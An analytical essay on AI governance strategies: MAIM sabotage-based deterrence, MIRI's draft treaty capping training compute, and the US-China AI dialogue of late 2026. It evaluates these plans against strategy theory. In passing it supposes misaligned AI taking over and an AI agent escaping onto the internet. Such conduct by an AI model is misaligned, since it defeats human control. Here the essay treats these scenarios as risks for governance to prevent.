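Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their strategy has three parts. Deterrence is meant to stop a great power from racing to superintelligence. Nonproliferation is meant to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening the American economy and armed forces, partly by making more chips at home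 in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrent named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

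The deterrence plan looks fairly well balanced by Lykke's standard, because the great powers already have most of the means. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

But the three lines conflict with one another. Nonproliferation requires companies to protect their model weights, while deterrence requires foreign spies to see what the companies are doing. If every company improved its security as Anthropic is trying to do during its six-week delay, rivals would find it harder to tell when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. A company could in theory keep out criminals while leaving a way in for a superpower's spies,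 but its head of security would probably not agree to this.

On a causal reading, the question is whether the threatened state would behave as the plan requires. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) assesses this using seven conditions drawn from deterrence research. The state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must exceed the gain the state expects, and the state must take both into account.

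According to MIRI, the red line is the weakest part of the plan. Hendrycks suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. By that point superintelligence could be close, and companies approach the line gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the work. A foreign government trying to enforce the line would have had to decide whether the self-improvement that Google DeepMind credited for a leap in its Gemini models was the forbidden activity or one more step towards it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts the red line with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

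Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example shows that a state can be vague about how it will respond, but it only partly supports their case, because a power grid failure is obvious and a rival may not notice when a laboratory stops needing its human researchers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also raises this difficulty.

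*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states improve visibility by demanding inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but to get them it has to threaten to respond to a crossing it cannot yet detect. Ordinary espionage could start the process because companies' security is lax, but it would become less useful as they improved it.

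MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If a training run goes wrong, developers can restart from an earlier copy of the model. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI admits that a few games are weak evidence, and real missiles might do more lasting damage than the players assumed.

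If sabotage only delays a project, a government may have little reason to give in to the threat. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as one whose programme is attacked. Suppose a government values success at 100 and halting at 0, and would lose 10 if saboteurs destroyed its project.

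| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Expected value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5 |

The government stops only if sabotage has more than about a 91 per cent chance of working. If the chance is 80 per cent, rivals would have to raise what the government loses by failing from 10 to more than 25, for example by threatening targets outside the AI industry. MIRI predicts this shift from denying a rival its goal to punishing it, and considers punishment much more likely than denial to lead to war.

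Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, would reveal its intentions and might choose less dangerous research methods. This is a reasonable case for the smaller end of slowing and shaping a rival's project, but they conclude that MAIM deters such projects altogether. A reader who writes down the ends at the start and checks them later, as Lykke's model encourages, would notice the change.

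The model is less helpful when the rival responds by defending itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. A planner using the model would conclude that the better defences had created a shortage of means, and might add stronger weapons. That would restore the balance between ends, ways and means but make the confrontation more dangerous.

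Hendrycks and Khoja think many such objections apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would spy on and sabotage one another anyway, and their proposals for talks and a gradual escalation ladder could make this less chaotic. But threatening sabotage openly can change what a rival does, for instance by giving it a reason to build its next data centre inside a mountain despite the cost.

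Two later proposals from RAND researchers rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

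A government can pursue resilience largely with means it controls, so resilience fits Lykke's model better than MAIM does. Resilience also contradicts MAIM, which keeps AI projects visible and vulnerable to sabotage. The disagreement is about whether a state that feels safe from sabotage will relax or race ahead, and comparing aims with resources cannot settle it.

### A treaty to halt development

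In its criticism of MAIM, MIRI recommends much earlier red lines, at chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Its draft agreement, published seven months later, takes this approach. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
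| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computing power they would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train anything on the scale of the leading systems.

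The rule on clusters is meant to prevent secret training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After three more years at that rate, the same result would take a twenty-seventh of the computing, and the 16 chips could finish in under two months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips.

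Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using supply records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. To check on research, governments would interview the people capable of advancing the field, who Scher and colleagues estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. States could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. The treaty would keep MAIM's threat of sabotage but add agreed rules and inspections.

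MIRI has none of these powers. Governments already have some of them, such as export controls and satellites, but would probably need new laws for others, including the authority to stop scientists from pursuing certain ideas. The Chinese and American governments would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto and active decisions would require consensus. The council would approve challenge inspections (surprise checks on suspicious sites). Taken on its own, the article on the council would let either government block an inspection of itself. The other could still use its own spies and satellites, which the draft protects.

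Under Lykke's model, the plan's biggest shortage is the political will to sign, which Scher and colleagues admit governments lack. MIRI's earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assumes this will in order to study verification. That is a fair way to divide up the research, but listing political will beside chips and inspectors in a strategy is misleading, because nobody can buy it or move it from another budget. Political will consists of other people's decisions, so the plan needs to explain what would change them.

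Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They also offer a staged version that starts with transparency and builds confidence, as arms control often has. But even a leader who believes the warnings may decide to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why with a comparison to nuclear war. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

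(cost + chance of failure × damage) ÷ chance of success

In the AI race, a rival may run the same risk whether or not the first state waits. The possible damage then counts equally against building and waiting, and drops out of the comparison. In a simplified version, the minimum prize is just the cost divided by the chance of success. With a cost of 10 and a 90 per cent chance of success, the results are:

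| Damage if the attempt fails | Minimum prize for a nuclear first strike | Minimum prize for building the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 122 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1,122 | 11 |

Making the disaster ten times worse does not discourage a state from building the AI, so convincing leaders of the danger would not be enough if each expected the other to continue.

The result changes if stopping can make the rival stop too. The damage then becomes a reason not to build, and the fear that Scher and colleagues hope to create can affect the decision. Verification is therefore more important than it looks in a list of ways and means. Inspectors catch cheats, and they also give each government reason to believe that its own restraint will make a difference. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

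Leaders also have selfish reasons to doubt that winning the race would be worth it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that usually support an American race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, rivals have a strong reason to fight before they lose. The paper concludes that a race would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and endanger liberal democracy. A treaty depends on leaders believing this and trusting the inspections.

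A causal reading must also cover what rivals do after they sign an agreement. They might hide chips, or continue banned research with fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses MIRI's agreement as its example, considers how the scarcity of human experts and the likely automation of research affect verification. If AI systems do most of the research, interviews with scientists will reveal less, and monitoring will depend more on tracking how chips are used.

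The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly covers the training of new AI models. They wrote that once an AI can do much of the work of developing AI, governments would also have to control how people run existing models. Now that OpenAI has its automated research intern, governments that adopted the draft might already need those more intrusive controls. The end would be the same as in 2025, but the means would no longer be adequate, and the political will would still be missing.

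Finally, the halt has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Because the draft allows existing chips to stay in use, a government that left the agreement could also restart quickly. Scher and colleagues say openly what could go wrong, and they accept this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI. Accepting risk is one of Lykke's four moves.

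### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American and Chinese leaders have since agreed to create one of the means that both plans call for. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American export controls on chips. At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

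The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not commit anyone to discussing machines that surpass people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun.

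A channel like this would help either plan. Governments could use it to explain their red lines under MAIM, and it resembles the confidence-building at the start of MIRI's staged treaty. It should work best when both sides want the same thing, such as containing an AI agent that escaped onto the internet. But a government secretly sabotaging its rival would have good reasons to stay silent or lie.

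Neither side has gained inspectors or a limit on training, and President Trump does not share the end those measures would serve. As the summit finished, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not combine its efforts with China's. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

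His reasoning is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect states to prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. The country that thinks it is ahead has the least to gain from letting others see its work. China might have to carry out the dangerous part of MAIM, threatening the American lead, before Washington accepted inspections.

Trump's remarks are also evidence against the idea that leaders will act once they understand the risk. He had heard lawmakers and technology executives call for slower progress, and he compared their fears to hoaxes. Scher and colleagues could answer that he has heard the argument but not understood it. But unless they say in advance what would count as understanding, no leader's refusal to act could prove them wrong.

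### A theory of victory for AI governance

Both plans describe what governments should prevent. In Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock argue that a government also needs to know what it is trying to reach. They propose "existential security" as the goal, a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. They call such a state an "endgame", after the chess player José Raúl Capablanca's advice to study endings first.

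A theory of victory, in their sense, combines an endgame with a plausible strategy for reaching it that would work in a range of possible futures. They describe three. Under a moratorium, countries would stop developing dangerous AI. Under an "AI leviathan", a powerful AI-enabled authority would enforce safety. Defensive acceleration would mean developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology.

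Their question shows that the plans differ in a way Lykke's model misses. "Prevent superintelligence" is a good end to match with resources, but it leaves open what comes afterwards. Scher and colleagues describe possible conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment research field with several years of success and a globally monitored development project. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify better. MAIM may give states that time, but they need another plan for how to use it.

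Katzke and Bullock require less of a plan than Eliot Cohen does, since his theory of victory has to explain why the plan should succeed. Their first two requirements, an endgame and a strategy, are close to Lykke's ends and ways, and only the word "plausible" implies that a causal argument is needed. Their third requirement, that the strategy should work in many futures, is more useful here. A moratorium that succeeds only if both the US and Chinese governments want it fails that test, unless its supporters can explain how they would cope if either refused.

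Calling the goal "victory" also assumes that people agree on it. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that the computer scientists Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton see AI as humanity's successor, though the reader did not share their view. Disagreement between governments is more common. If Trump regards a lasting American lead as victory, he and Xi cannot both win, and a strategy for existential security has to give at least one of them a reason to want something else.

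A later paper, *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, argues that the right policy depends on one's broader view of how the world can get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. It considers three dangers together: takeover by misaligned AI, war between competing states, and a small group using AI to seize power. A strategy that reduces one can increase another. MIRI's treaty, for example, would reduce the risk of AI takeover but give two governments extensive powers over computing and research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of concentrating power this way, but argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate it more.

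BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in a course on AI, lists Katzke and Bullock's essay as optional reading. It also recommends a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that compares the assumptions in five American governance proposals about who would oversee AI, who would take part and whether the mechanism would work. The first two assumptions concern authority, which Lykke could take for granted when he planned for the Gulf. Both are fairly clear for MIRI's treaty, which the United States and China would oversee together while trying to bring in everyone else. The simplest form of MAIM has no overseer, and each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.
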